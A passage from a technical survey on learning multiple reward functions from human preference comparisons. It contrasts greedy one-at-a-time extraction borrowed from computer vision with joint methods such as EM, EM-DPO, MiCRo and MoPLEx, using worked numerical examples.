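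The general results for these methods cover convex loss functions, where every local minimum is also a global one, under conditions on the gradients. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex when rewards are weighted sums of known features, so learning from preference data can meet the convexity requirement. But the methods only guarantee that one answer on the list is accurate for each large enough mode. Other answers may correspond to no one's goal, so the number of goals can't be inferred from the length of the list.

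Choosing from the list takes a small amount of data from a known source. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and estimate that choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified data points. For a household robot, the verified data could be a few answers from the person it will serve. If the list contains Ana's and Ben's reward functions, one choice between the top and bottom shelves identifies the person correctly 88% of the time, and the majority of three independent answers does so 96% of the time. These answers show which reward function to use for this person, and the other can still be correct for the other person.

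### The case for extracting one goal at a time

Greedy extraction is simple to build because each round fits a single model. The developer doesn't need to know the number of goals in advance, although the tolerance and the minimum number of inliers strongly affect how many the search finds. If the search stops early, it will usually have found the most common goal. A developer could also extend noise-robust reward learning by using greedy extraction to look for a second goal among the answers that a method such as R³M marks as corrupt.

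The approach also tolerates answers that fit no goal, such as careless rankings. These answers make good samples rarer, but the learner doesn't have to model how they arose. In computer vision, Vincent and Laganière's photographs show that a search can cope with a lot of irrelevant data when a wrong match rarely fits a wall by chance. A search over pairwise comparisons would tolerate much less, because a careless answer would fit a goal by chance more often.

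When the models are well separated, finding them one at a time can be nearly as accurate as finding them together. Zuliani, Kenney and Manjunath (2005), in *The MultiRANSAC Algorithm and Its Application to Detect Planar Homographies*, tested both approaches on four parallel line segments with 50 points each, hidden among 300 random points. At the lowest noise level, sequential RANSAC correctly identified 93.8% of the inliers and their joint method 96.0%, but sequential RANSAC took about a quarter as many iterations. On three pairs of photographs, sequential RANSAC found slightly more inliers than the joint method on two and one fewer on the third, though Zuliani and colleagues caution that more inliers don't necessarily mean better estimates.

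By 2020, most leading methods in computer vision fitted several models at once. In *CONSAC*, Kluger, Brachmann and colleagues (2020) returned to finding them one after another and reported the best results at the time on several tasks. They trained a neural network to guide each round of sampling away from the models already found. They also ran the whole search several times and kept the set of models that together explained the data best, so a bad first choice in one run did not necessarily determine the result. Plain sequential RANSAC lacks this protection. When Zuliani and colleagues increased the noise by about a third, its share of correctly identified inliers fell to 37.3%.

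## Why does extracting one goal at a time fail when there are several?

Noise alone was enough to make sequential RANSAC fail on parallel line segments. With preference comparisons, extracting one goal at a time can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. The worked examples below are artificial and assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the speed and gentleness of a movement, and that the differences in features between the two options are spread evenly in all directions. Except where stated, people answer without error.

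In this setting, two reward functions whose weights point t degrees apart agree on a share

1 − t/180

of all pairs. With two features, each reward function draws a line through zero and prefers one option or the other depending on which side of the line the difference in features falls. The two lines cross at angle t, so the reward functions disagree only in the two wedges between them, which cover 2t of the 360 degrees. Goals at right angles agree on half of all pairs, and opposite goals on none. The formula also holds with more than two features.

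### A compromise can beat every real goal

Suppose three equally large groups judge how a robot moves the banana. One cares only about speed, one only about gentleness and one only about tidiness, so their weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all at right angles. The first group's reward function explains all of that group's comparisons and half of everyone else's, which makes

1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 66.7%

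of the total. The weights (1, 1, 1) lie 54.7 degrees from each group's weights and explain 1 − 54.7/180 = 69.6% of the comparisons. No other weights explain more. A search that keeps the candidate with the most inliers will therefore return a goal that nobody has.

The compromise has a bigger lead when there are more groups.

| Equal groups at right angles | Explained by a real goal | Explained by the compromise |
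|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 60.2% |

A large enough group prevents this. If the groups' goals are at right angles and their shares are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the first group's goal explains the most comparisons only if

p₁ > √(p₂² + p₃² + …).

The left side is the rate at which a candidate loses the first group's comparisons as it tilts away from that group's goal, and the right side is the fastest rate at which it can gain comparisons from the other groups. Any majority of the comparisons is enough when there are two groups, and when there are three, with the smaller two equal in size, the largest needs more than 41%. So stopping early yields the most common goal only if that goal's group has a large enough share of the comparisons.

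In the example with three equal groups, the second round does even worse. The first round removed every comparison that (1, 1, 1) explains, so the only direction that explains all the rest is its opposite, (−1, −1, −1). The search ends with one goal for fast, gentle, tidy movements, with a share of 69.6%, and one for slow, rough, messy movements, with a share of 30.4%. Neither is one of the three real goals, although together they explain every comparison.

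### Removal distorts the goals that remain

Now suppose there are only two groups. People who care only about speed make 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and people who care only about gentleness make the other 400. The speed group has a majority, so the first round finds its goal exactly. That goal explains all of the speed group's comparisons and half of the gentleness group's, or 80% of the total.

| What the person chose | Speed group | Gentleness group | After the first round |
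|---|---|---|---|
| An option both faster and gentler | 300 | 200 | Removed |
| The faster but rougher option | 300 | 0 | Removed |
| The gentler but slower option | 0 | 200 | Kept |

In all 200 remaining comparisons, the person chose the gentler, slower option, so we can't tell from these choices whether they like gentleness or dislike speed. All of the choices can be explained by liking gentleness alone, with weights (0, 1), by disliking speed alone, with weights (−1, 0), or by any direction in between.

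The learner still has to pick one direction. A common choice is the maximum-margin fit, which selects the weights that predict the remaining comparisons by the widest margin. This gives (−0.71, 0.71), the middle of the range, which is 45 degrees from the gentleness group's real goal. The fitted reward function treats people who don't care about speed as if they disliked it as much as they like gentleness. It would score a slow, rough movement higher than a fast, gentle one if the difference in speed were larger than the difference in gentleness. It predicts only 75% of the gentleness group's choices. The estimated shares are also wrong, at 80% and 20% instead of 60% and 40%.

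The same argument works for goals at any angle t. The weights that explain the leftover comparisons range from the second goal to the opposite of the first, which is a range of 180 − t degrees. The middle of this range is therefore

(180 − t) / 2 = 90 − t/2

degrees from the second goal.

| Angle between the goals | Error in the second goal | Second group's choices predicted by its recovered goal | Predicted by the first group's goal |
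|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 75° | 58% | 83% |
| 60° | 60° | 67% | 67% |
| 90° | 45° | 75% | 50% |
| 120° | 30° | 83% | 33% |
| 150° | 15° | 92% | 17% |

Extracting one goal at a time works worst when the goals are similar. If they are less than 60 degrees apart, the first group's reward function would suit the second group better than the one recovered for it.

More data doesn't correct this error. In the greedy extraction example with 700 and 300 comparisons, the goals were 120 degrees apart, so the second estimate would end up 30 degrees off with any number of comparisons. People who put a weight of 0.87 on gentleness and −0.5 on speed, a mild dislike, would get weights of 0.5 and −0.87, as if they mainly disliked speed.

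The order of extraction determines which goal is distorted, and that order can depend on chance. If the speed group made 52% of 1,000 comparisons and the gentleness group made 48%, the gentleness goal would explain more comparisons than the speed goal in about one dataset in ten. The gentleness goal would then be extracted first, and the speed goal would be distorted. A compromise between the two could also come first by chance, because all the directions between them explain almost the same number of comparisons.

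The refitting step can also distort the first goal. A maximum-margin fit to the 800 explained comparisons recovers the speed goal, but a fit with a heavy penalty on large weights follows the average of these comparisons. That average is 14 degrees away from the speed goal, towards gentleness, because 200 of the comparisons came from the gentleness group.

### A joint fit to the same comparisons

The 1,000 comparisons contain enough information to recover both goals. Everyone chooses an option that is both faster and gentler, but when one option is faster and the other gentler, 60% choose the faster one. A mixture of the two real goals with shares of 60% and 40% predicts exactly these rates. With enough data, any other two goals or shares would get the rate wrong for some pairs of options.

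We can measure the difference by the average of −log P, where P is the probability a model assigns to the recorded choice. Lower values are better.

| Model | Comparisons explained by at least one goal | Average −log P |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 60%, gentleness 40% | 100% | 0.337 |
| Speed 80%, tilted goal 20% (greedy result) | 100% | 0.445 |
| Speed 80%, opposite of speed 20% | 100% | 0.500 |

These models have the same number of inliers, because every comparison fits at least one goal in each model. They differ in the probability they assign to the comparisons, which also depends on how often people make each choice. The greedy result predicts that 80% of people choose the faster, rougher option, but only 60% do.

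A joint fit also divides the credit for the 500 comparisons that both goals explain. At the correct solution, 40% of that credit, equivalent to 200 comparisons, goes to gentleness. Adding the 200 comparisons that only gentleness explains gives the correct total of 400. The 200 shared comparisons are also the evidence that the gentleness group doesn't dislike speed.

In this example, the learner can remove the distortion by keeping the 800 explained comparisons at a reduced weight instead of deleting them, as in the staged method of Meek and colleagues. If the new mode has a provisional share of 40% and starts by giving both options the same probability, each explained comparison gets a weight of 0.25 and each unexplained one a weight of 1. The direction that explains the largest total weight of comparisons is then exactly the gentleness goal. Any weight between zero and two thirds on the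 explained comparisons would give the same result. But this method takes the first goal as given, so it can't help when the first goal is a compromise.

### Why a single comparison is a weak test

A small group's goal barely stands out because even an unrelated goal explains half of all comparisons. If a group supplies 10% of the comparisons and its goal is at right angles to everyone else's, that goal explains 55% of all comparisons, only five percentage points more than an unrelated one.

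Comparisons also differ from points in an image because the opposite of a reward function correctly ranks every pair that the function gets wrong. Once a search has found one goal and removed the comparisons it explains, the opposite goal can explain all the rest. A search that runs until no comparisons remain may therefore return no more than two goals, even if there are ten groups.

Mistakes make this worse. Suppose people in the example with 600 and 400 comparisons answer wrongly 10% of the time. The first round still finds the speed goal and leaves about 260 comparisons, 60 of them mistakes by the speed group. The gentleness goal fits 210 of the 260, but the opposite of the speed goal fits all of them. The second round therefore now returns the opposite of the speed goal, which is 90 degrees from the gentleness goal.

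Changing the tolerance doesn't fix the problem. Suppose all pairs differ by the same overall amount, and a comparison counts as explained only if the predicted reward gap is at least 17% of the largest possible gap. Without mistakes, the best first estimate is 10 degrees off and the second is 45 degrees off. The two rounds leave 67 comparisons unexplained, all from the speed group, because their predicted gaps are below 17%. A developer who requires at least 50 inliers for a goal would therefore find a third group that doesn't exist, while one who requires 100 would stop at two. A looser test, which also accepts wrong predictions if the gap is below 17%, removes 844 comparisons in the first round. The second goal is then 55 degrees off, with an estimated share of 16%.

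Testing all of an annotator's answers together helps more, for example by requiring a goal to predict at least eight of their ten choices. The speed goal passes this test for everyone in the speed group but for only 5.5% of the gentleness group. The first round therefore keeps nearly all the gentleness annotators, with their answers intact. About 48% of those answers agree with the speed goal, compared with 50% before removal, so the distortion almost disappears.

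Similar goals are still hard to separate. If the two goals are 30 degrees apart, 78% of the second group passes the test for the first goal, so the first round removes that 78% too.

Depending on the threshold, the test can also fail to rule out the compromise. In the example with three equal groups, (1, 1, 1) predicts at least eight of ten answers for 37.2% of annotators, while each real goal does so for 37.0%. If the developer requires nine correct predictions, the compromise passes for only 14.3% of annotators, while each real goal passes for 34.0%. The stricter threshold works much better here because the annotators in this example make no mistakes. If they answered wrongly 10% of the time, it would reject about a quarter of the annotators who share the goal being tested.

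### Evidence from computer vision

Computer vision researchers noticed related problems long before anyone applied mixtures to human feedback for language models. Zuliani and colleagues observed that errors in identifying the first model's inliers made the estimates of later models unstable. At a noise level where sequential RANSAC correctly identified 37.3% of the inliers, their joint method, MultiRANSAC, identified 86.0% but took nearly four times as many iterations.

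Magri and Fusiello (2016), in *Multiple Models Fitting as a Set Coverage Problem*, tested more directly whether greedy selection caused the failure. They gave a greedy method and a global one the same pool of candidate models and the same tolerance, so the methods differed only in how they chose from the pool. On a similar set of four segments, the greedy method misclassified 39.2% of the points and the global one 12.0%. They attribute the greedy method's errors to a wrong first choice that made it misinterpret everything after it.

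On 51 videos in which two or three objects moved separately, the average error was 10.9% for the greedy method and 1.0% for the global one, but the median error was zero for both. The greedy method therefore made no mistakes in at least half the videos but failed badly in some of the others. On traffic videos with three moving objects, its average error was 28.7%, compared with 0.35% for the global method.

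Magri and Fusiello point out another weakness of sequential RANSAC. When models intersect, it removes the points they share after finding the first model, so it can't use those points to find later ones. This loss is often small for lines in an image, because two lines usually share only a few points. But two goals at right angles share half of all comparisons, so the loss is far more serious for preferences.

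Barath, Rozumnyi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Geometric Models by Clustering in the Consensus Space*, add that sequential RANSAC assigns each point to the first model that fits it, even if a later one fits better. In the speed and gentleness example, this is how 200 of the gentleness group's comparisons were assigned to the speed goal.

Some evidence favors greedy extraction. Kluger and colleagues found that sequential RANSAC misclassified 11.1% of the points on flat surfaces in pairs of photographs, fewer than several joint methods, including PEARL (15.1%) and Magri and Fusiello's global method (66.9%). Sequential RANSAC also came third of seven methods at finding vanishing points in a new dataset of indoor scenes.

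Those results partly reflect how sensitive the joint methods were to their settings. The figures for PEARL and the global method came from an earlier comparison that used the same parameters for every scene. Magri and Fusiello had reported an error of only 12.9% for the global method on the same photographs, using a tolerance calculated from the correct answers, which a developer working with real feedback wouldn't have. Joint selection removes the dependence on early choices, but it can still fail if the tolerance is wrong.

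Kluger and colleagues also explain why removing inliers can't solve the whole problem. Removing them reduces interference in later rounds, but the points from all the other models are still present in the first round, which is when the compromise goal is selected.

### Repairs, and whether they suit preferences

MultiRANSAC looks for a known number of models at once. In each iteration, it draws a sample for one model, sets aside that model's inliers, and repeats until it has a full set. It then combines this set with the best set so far, taking the model with the most inliers first, then repeatedly adding the largest remaining model whose inliers don't overlap with those already chosen. A bad model from one iteration can therefore be replaced by a better one from another.

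The ban on overlap is a drawback even in images. Toldo and Fusiello (2010) note in *Real-time Incremental J-linkage for Robust Multiple Structures Estimation* that MultiRANSAC fails when several models intersect. For preferences, the ban rules out almost every correct answer. If feature differences are spread evenly, two goals share no explained comparisons only when they are exact opposites.

Magri and Fusiello's global method, RansaCov, lets a point belong to several models. It first generates a large pool of candidate models by random sampling and lists the inliers of each. It then refits the candidates and discards any whose inliers are all covered by larger ones. Finally, an optimisation program selects at most k candidates that together explain as many points as possible, leaving outliers unexplained. Finding the best selection is hard in general, and the running time in their tests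 grew exponentially with the number of points.

RansaCov can't separate goals from anonymous pairs, because any reward function and its opposite together explain every pair. It could work well if the data points were annotators instead. In the example with three equal groups and ten answers per annotator, a compromise explains slightly more annotators than any real goal does under the eight-out-of-ten test. But the three real goals together explain every annotator, and replacing one of them with the compromise would leave some annotators unexplained. The developer would still have to choose k and the tolerance.

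A simpler greedy selection of k models from the same pool is guaranteed to explain at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many points as the best selection of k models would. But explaining many points is little evidence that the models are right. In the example with three groups, greedy extraction explained all the comparisons with two goals that nobody had.

PEARL uses an objective function instead of selecting inlier sets. The function adds up each point's distance from its assigned model, a fixed penalty for each model in use, and a penalty for neighbouring points assigned to different models. To lower its value, the algorithm alternates between reassigning points and refitting models, so points can leave a model that was wrong at the start. The fixed penalty discourages unnecessary models, but its size is difficult to choose because it has to balance accuracy against the number of models.

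For comparisons, the distance could be a penalty for predicting a choice badly, and answers from the same annotator could take the place of neighbouring points. The algorithm would then assign all of an annotator's answers to the same goal, so it would have to find goals that are consistent with many answers by one person. If it assigned each comparison separately to the goal that fits best, a goal and its opposite could again explain every comparison.

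Barath and Matas combined the two approaches in Progressive-X. Their algorithm proposes one model at a time, scoring it mainly on the points that the current models don't explain. It rejects proposals that are too similar to the current models, then runs PEARL on all the points and models together. Points can move between models after each proposal, and the algorithm can drop a model that is no longer useful. On the photographs of flat surfaces, Progressive-X had an average error of 6.9%, compared with 11.1% for sequential RANSAC.

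This design seems the most promising for preferences, with one change. After each proposal, the learner should refit a mixture, including the shares, instead of assigning each comparison to a single goal. In the example with speed and gentleness, the second proposal might still be the tilted goal. But the refit would use all 1,000 comparisons, and the two real goals would give them a higher probability. The refit could also move a compromise towards a real goal as the learner adds others, if it doesn't get stuck in a poor solution.

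In a later method, Barath and colleagues went further and let a point belong to more than one model. They show points arranged in nine visible lines, and an algorithm can't find all nine if each point may belong to only one. Their method collects models that have enough support of their own, then merges those that share more than roughly 20% of their inliers, so the order in which it finds the models no longer matters. They tested it by fitting line segments to the paths of fast-moving objects in 470 images. The average distance from the true path was 2.84 pixels, compared with 6.08 for sequential RANSAC. The advantage was much smaller on an easier set of 322 images, where the averages were 1.39 and 1.66 pixels.

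A preference comparison can realistically support several goals, but counting only the comparisons that earlier goals don't explain is an unreliable way to tell which goals are real. Among the comparisons that the speed goal doesn't explain, the gentleness goal explains 200, and so does the opposite of the speed goal. Merging overlapping candidates is risky too. With a threshold of 20%, the method would combine the speed and gentleness goals, which both explain 500 of the 1,000 comparisons. A higher threshold could keep those two apart but still combine similar goals, since goals 30 degrees apart agree on 83% of pairs.

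*PARSAC* (Kluger and Rosenhahn, 2024) searches for all the models in parallel instead of one at a time. A neural network takes all the points as input and gives each one a separate set of weights for every possible model. The algorithm then runs a RANSAC-like search for each model, using the weights both to draw samples and to count inliers. Without the weights in the count, the searches would tend to find the same dominant model. The method was very fast, taking about five milliseconds per image to find vanishing points. It had the lowest error of the four methods tested on a new synthetic dataset of flat surfaces, but the highest on the older photographs.

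A network could in principle learn similar weights for annotators, but it would need many training datasets in which the true goals are known. Simulated annotators could supply these datasets, though the network might then learn patterns that real people don't follow. PARSAC also can't find more models than the maximum the developer sets before training.

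## How do joint methods fit all the goals at once?

Joint methods keep every answer and estimate all the modes together, so an answer that fits two goals can count partly towards each. The best known is expectation-maximization (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in general form in 1977. EM starts with a rough guess about every mode, then alternates between estimating which mode produced each answer and refitting the modes to the answers they probably produced.

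### One round of EM

With M modes, reward functions r₁ to r_M and mixing shares α₁ to α_M, the first step calculates the probability that mode c produced answer i:

γ(i, c) = α_c · P(answer i | r_c) / [α₁ · P(answer i | r₁) + … + α_M · P(answer i | r_M)].

The second step sets each share to the average of these probabilities over the n answers,

new α_c = [γ(1, c) + … + γ(n, c)] / n,

and refits each reward function with the same probabilities as weights:

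new r_c = the r that maximises γ(1, c) · log P(answer 1 | r) + … + γ(n, c) · log P(answer n | r).

The refit is ordinary Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce fitting, except that an answer with a γ of 0.8 counts as eight tenths of an answer.

Each round either raises the probability that the model assigns to the data or leaves it unchanged. To see why, let P_c be the probability of an answer under mode c. For any positive weights q₁ to q_M that sum to 1,

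log(α₁P₁ + … + α_M P_M) ≥ q₁ · log(α₁P₁ / q₁) + … + q_M · log(α_M P_M / q_M),

and the two sides are equal when the q's are the γ's. The first step makes the right side equal to the left. The second step makes the right side as large as possible, and the left side can't be smaller than the right, so it can't fall. This guarantees a better fit, but the modes can still be wrong.

Suppose five people each compare three pairs of movements: A with B, C with D, and E with F. Each person has one goal, so EM calculates one γ per person from the product of the probabilities of their three answers. The starting guess gives each mode a share of one half. It sets the probabilities of choosing A, C and E at 0.6 each under mode 1 and 0.4 each under mode 2.

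The probability of choosing A, C and E is then 0.6³ = 0.216 under mode 1 and 0.4³ = 0.064 under mode 2. The two modes have equal shares, so the probability that someone who made these choices belongs to mode 1 is 0.216 / 0.280 = 0.771.

| Choices | People | Probability of mode 1, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 2 | 0.771 | 0.881 |
| A, C, F | 1 | 0.600 | 0.741 |
| B, D, E | 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
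| B, D, F | 1 | 0.229 | 0.088 |

The first-round probabilities for the five people add up to 2.771, so mode 1's new share is 2.771 / 5 = 0.554. The weighted rate at which its members chose A is

(0.771 + 0.771 + 0.600) / 2.771 = 0.773.

Each movement appears in only one pair, so the refit can match this rate exactly with a reward gap of ln(0.773 / 0.227) = 1.23 between A and B. Similarly, mode 1 now picks C 77.3% of the time and E 70.1% of the time, while mode 2 picks A and C 38.5% of the time each and E 47.4% of the time. These new modes produce the second-round probabilities in the table.

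After two more rounds, every person belongs to one of the modes with probability above 99%, and the shares approach 60% and 40%. Everyone in mode 1 chose A and C, so those reward gaps would grow without limit. A small penalty on large rewards prevents this, as it does with a single reward function.

The starting guess must be different for each mode. If both had started with a probability of 0.5 for every option, each person would have had a γ of 0.5, the refit would have been the same for both modes, and they would have stayed identical however many rounds were run.

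### Pooling one person's answers

Each answer a person gives multiplies the odds that they have one goal instead of another. Before any answers, Ana's 60% share and Ben's 40% share give odds of 1.5 for Ana over Ben. Ana is 7.4 times as likely as Ben to choose the top shelf over the bottom one, so that choice raises the odds to 11 and the probability of Ana to 92%. Three such choices raise the probability to 99.8%.

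Questions that people in both modes answer similarly give much less evidence about which mode a person is in. If people in one mode pick an option 80% of the time and people in the other pick it 60% of the time, an answer from someone in the first mode raises the log-odds of that mode by only 0.09 on average. An answer from Ana about the top and bottom shelves raises them by 1.52, about as much as 17 answers to the other question.

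Pooling can also make a wrong conclusion look almost certain. Suppose someone has both goals at different times and picks the top shelf in six out of ten comparisons. If we assume all ten answers come from one mode, the odds of Ana become 1.5 × 7.4² = 82, a probability of 98.8%. For people like the driver who is sometimes in a hurry, it would be safer to pool only answers from the same session.

### Sampling the modes and choosing the questions

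Myers and colleagues treat each ranking as a separate draw from the mixture, so one person can switch between modes. They describe their 2021 method as the first for mixtures of Plackett-Luce models with a continuous space of reward functions. Earlier work on these mixtures estimated a separate reward for each item on a fixed list.

EM gives a single best estimate, but they also wanted to know how uncertain it was so they could choose the next question well. In their prior, each feature weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and all mixing shares are equally likely. Multiplying the prior by the mixture probability of every ranking so far gives the posterior, up to a constant.

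They draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which starts from some set of modes and shares and proposes a small random change. If the change raises the posterior probability, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. After enough steps, the current state is approximately a random sample from the posterior.

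A posterior over several goals has several peaks, and a single sampling chain can stay near one of them for a long time. Myers and colleagues therefore run 100 chains of 200 steps and keep only the last state of each. In a small demonstration, 100 chains of 20 steps covered two peaks much more evenly than one chain of 2,000 steps. But the two peaks represented the same pair of goals listed in opposite orders, so missing one would have done no harm. The demonstration doesn't show that the chains would find peaks representing different goals, and the paper doesn't prove it.

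The samples then determine which ranking to ask for next. The method looks for the set of options with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the modes and shares were known.

Suppose the learner considers two mixtures equally likely. If one predicts that people choose the top shelf over the bottom one 88% of the time and the other predicts 12%, asking someone to choose between the shelves gives 0.47 bits of information about which mixture is right. If both predict 50%, the answer is just as hard to guess but gives no information about the mixtures.

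An older rule, volume removal, can choose this kind of useless question, such as a comparison between two nearly identical movements. Information gain avoids them, but choosing the best question at each step does not guarantee a good sequence. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be much worse than the best possible sequence.

The tests used a simulated lunar lander, with 1,000 recorded flights, and the robot with the banana, with 351 recorded movements. With 1,000 flights, there are more than a quadrillion possible sets of six flights, so the program uses simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective.

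The first test simulated 100 pairs of experts, each with randomly drawn weights and shares, who ranked six randomly chosen options in each of 15 queries. The two-mode model's error fell as rankings came in, while a single reward function did not improve. In a second test with 75 pairs, active queries gave significantly lower error than random ones for the lander but not for the banana robot. Models learned from active queries predicted new rankings better in both cases, and matched the final performance of random queries with about 35% and 25% less data, respectively.

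Two studies then used real people. In the first, 24 people ranked lander flights. Each query came with an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. One instruction had a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the choice was hidden from the learner. In the second, 26 people worked in 13 pairs and ranked the banana movements by their own preferences. Each person or pair answered 15 active queries, 15 random ones and 10 more for evaluation. Active queries needed about 35% less data than random ones in the lander study and 10% less in the banana study.

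People's true weights were unknown, so the studies could measure how well the model predicted new rankings but not whether the recovered modes were correct. After 15 random queries, the average log-probability of a new ranking was −5.91 for the lander and −4.70 for the banana. Giving all 720 orders of six options the same probability would score −6.58 in natural logarithms, so the lander predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The single-goal baseline scored −8.23 and −5.21, but it only added up the features of people's top choices. A properly fitted single Plackett-Luce model might have done better.

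### From robots to language models

Methods for language models use the same kind of mixture but differ in which answers must come from the same mode.

| Method | What always comes from one mode | Mixing shares | How it fits the modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and colleagues | One ranking | Same for every question | Sampling from the posterior |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | All of one annotator's answers | Same for every question | EM |
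| Shen and colleagues | One comparison | Depend on the prompt | Gradient descent |
| Li and colleagues | One ranking | Same for every question | EM |

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) learns several reward models and then trains a language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Park and colleagues (2024) train language models for separate groups without fitting explicit reward models. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, both methods use hard clustering, which assigns data entirely to the most probable group instead of splitting it across groups.

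Hard clustering can distort the modes when each person gives few answers. Suppose a learner starts with the correct rewards and shares for Ana and Ben, then gets one anonymous comparison of the top and bottom shelves from each of many people. Hard clustering assigns everyone who chose the top shelf to Ana's group and everyone who chose the bottom shelf to Ben's. Refitting then gives two groups that never make mistakes, with shares of 58% and 42%. EM would keep the correct rewards and shares. If each person answered ten times, hard clustering would put fewer than 1 in 500 people in the wrong group, so its results would nearly match EM's.

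### EM with a language model for each goal

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with DPO in a method called EM-DPO. It trains one language model per mode and reads the rewards off the models themselves. A response has a high reward for a mode if that mode's language model gives it a higher probability than the starting model does:

reward = β · log(probability under the mode's model / probability under the starting model),

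where β is a constant. Each round of EM calculates one γ per annotator from all their answers, then continues training every model with those weights. The method assumes that each annotator has one goal and that this goal doesn't affect which prompts they see.

Their largest test simulated 1,500 annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 opinion questions. The simulated annotators chose answers at the rates found in national polls. For each country, the researchers reported the accuracy of the model that suited it best. Averaging their figures over the four countries gives 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for ordinary DPO and 74.0% for models trained with the true country labels.

 

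The gap between ordinary DPO and the true labels was only one percentage point, so this test left little room for any method to help.

EM-DPO produced larger reward margins between preferred and rejected answers, averaging 1.38, compared with 1.03 for ordinary DPO and 1.11 with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. The models may also have become more confident, since accuracy barely changed and the method trains over five rounds.

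Another baseline used K-means, a standard clustering method, to group annotators by the average content of the texts they preferred, then trained a model for each group. It reached 73.3%, almost the same as EM-DPO, with only two groups, whereas tuning had favoured four for EM-DPO. In the personality test with choices among three phrases, EM-DPO beat this baseline by 2 to 4 percentage points for each group.

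Once the modes are known, Chidambaram and colleagues train a single model to minimise the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by not getting its own best model. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change its regret, so this target avoids one problem with maximising the reward of the worst-off group. On the opinion data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

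### Shares that depend on the prompt

Shen and colleagues don't run EM in separate steps. Their method, MiCRo, adjusts all the reward functions and shares at once by gradient descent on the mixture probability. The result is closely related, because

slope of log(α₁P₁ + … + α_M P_M) with respect to r_c = γ(c) · slope of log P_c with respect to r_c.

Each training step is therefore a small, partial refit with EM's weights. Each reward function is a single output layer on top of the same frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. A small network, the router, calculates the shares from the prompt.

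Shen and colleagues trained on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, which rate responses on several criteria. They turned the ratings into comparisons, mixed the criteria together, and left out pairs on which all criteria agreed. For each criterion, they reported the accuracy of the best reward function. The average on RPR was 92.1%, which they describe as a 40% relative improvement over a single reward function. A mixture with the same shares for all prompts scored about 5 points lower, so most of the improvement came from having several reward functions to choose from.

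In the second stage, the prompt includes a description of what the user wants, and the router learns from 50 such examples per criterion. For each example, it moves the shares towards

new share of mode c ∝ old share × P_c^(1/τ),

where τ is a temperature setting. When τ is 1, this is exactly the γ of EM. Accuracy was 82.2% on RPR, compared with 78.4% for fixed shares and 65.9% for a single reward function. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 78.3%, 76.0% and 76.3%.

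The single reward function trained on RPR was an unusually weak baseline. One trained on HelpSteer2 reached 77.5% on the same RPR test, and one trained on a large general dataset reached 80.0%. With the general dataset, MiCRo improved the result by only one percentage point.

### Making long rankings affordable

MoPLEx, Li and colleagues' method, adds generated responses to the rankings and then runs EM on them. With 12 modes and 26 responses per prompt, calculating every reward exactly would take 312 calculations per prompt in each round. MoPLEx instead calculates exact rewards for only a few responses, called anchors, and estimates the rest.

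To do this, it treats the reward as a function of the response's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. If h is the embedding of a response y and h₀ that of an anchor y₀, then

r(y) ≈ r(y₀) + (slope of r at h₀) · (h − h₀).

The method averages these estimates over all the anchors. With six anchors, it needs 72 exact calculations per prompt instead of 312. It doesn't train on the estimated rewards directly, but they affect the ranking probabilities and therefore the γ's.

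Li and colleagues report an error of less than 5% on models with up to 34 billion parameters. This is an average squared relative error, so the typical error is up to about 22% of the reward. The error is much smaller for responses close to the anchor.

On UltraFeedback, the shortcut halved memory use and accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 75.6% for the full calculation. The paper's largest reductions came from using two anchors on the Persona dataset, which cut running time by half and memory use by two thirds. But with rankings of 26 responses, two anchors gave an accuracy of only 63.8%, compared with 76.4% for six.

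The paper's main reported results are average improvements of 43.7% in clustering accuracy and 15.2% in ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback and Persona, though both figures need careful interpretation.

| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering: MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Clustering: best other mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Ranking: MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Ranking: best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |
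| Ranking: best other mixture | 60.6% | 53.2% |

The 43.7 figure is the percentage-point difference on UltraFeedback alone, and the difference on Persona is 37.5 points. The 15.2 figure matches the average percentage-point difference from the best single model, (11.7 + 18.7) / 2, although the text calls it a relative improvement over other mixtures. The average difference from the best other mixtures is 18.8 points.

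The paper's measure of ranking accuracy may also favour mixtures. It assigns each test ranking to the mode with the highest γ and then checks that mode's predictions, but γ depends on the ranking that the mode is supposed to predict. If two modes each predicted a comparison at random, choosing the one that fits the answer better would give an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for a single random model.

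The other mixtures did worse than a single model on both datasets. Their clustering accuracy on UltraFeedback was close to the 25% expected by chance, so they probably divided the data among several models without finding the real groups. Persona has only 1,905 training comparisons, or about 159 for each of its 12 profiles, so dividing them leaves each model with little data. Methods can reduce this problem by sharing most parameters between modes, as Shen and colleagues do with their frozen reward model.

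### Bad starts, duplicates and collapse

EM can stop at a poor solution even when the data clearly determine a better one. Suppose three groups of equal size answer 30 questions about whether a movement is worth extra battery power. The movement is faster in ten questions, gentler in another ten and tidier in the last ten. People accept the extra battery use 90% of the time for the quality they care about and 10% of the time for the other two.

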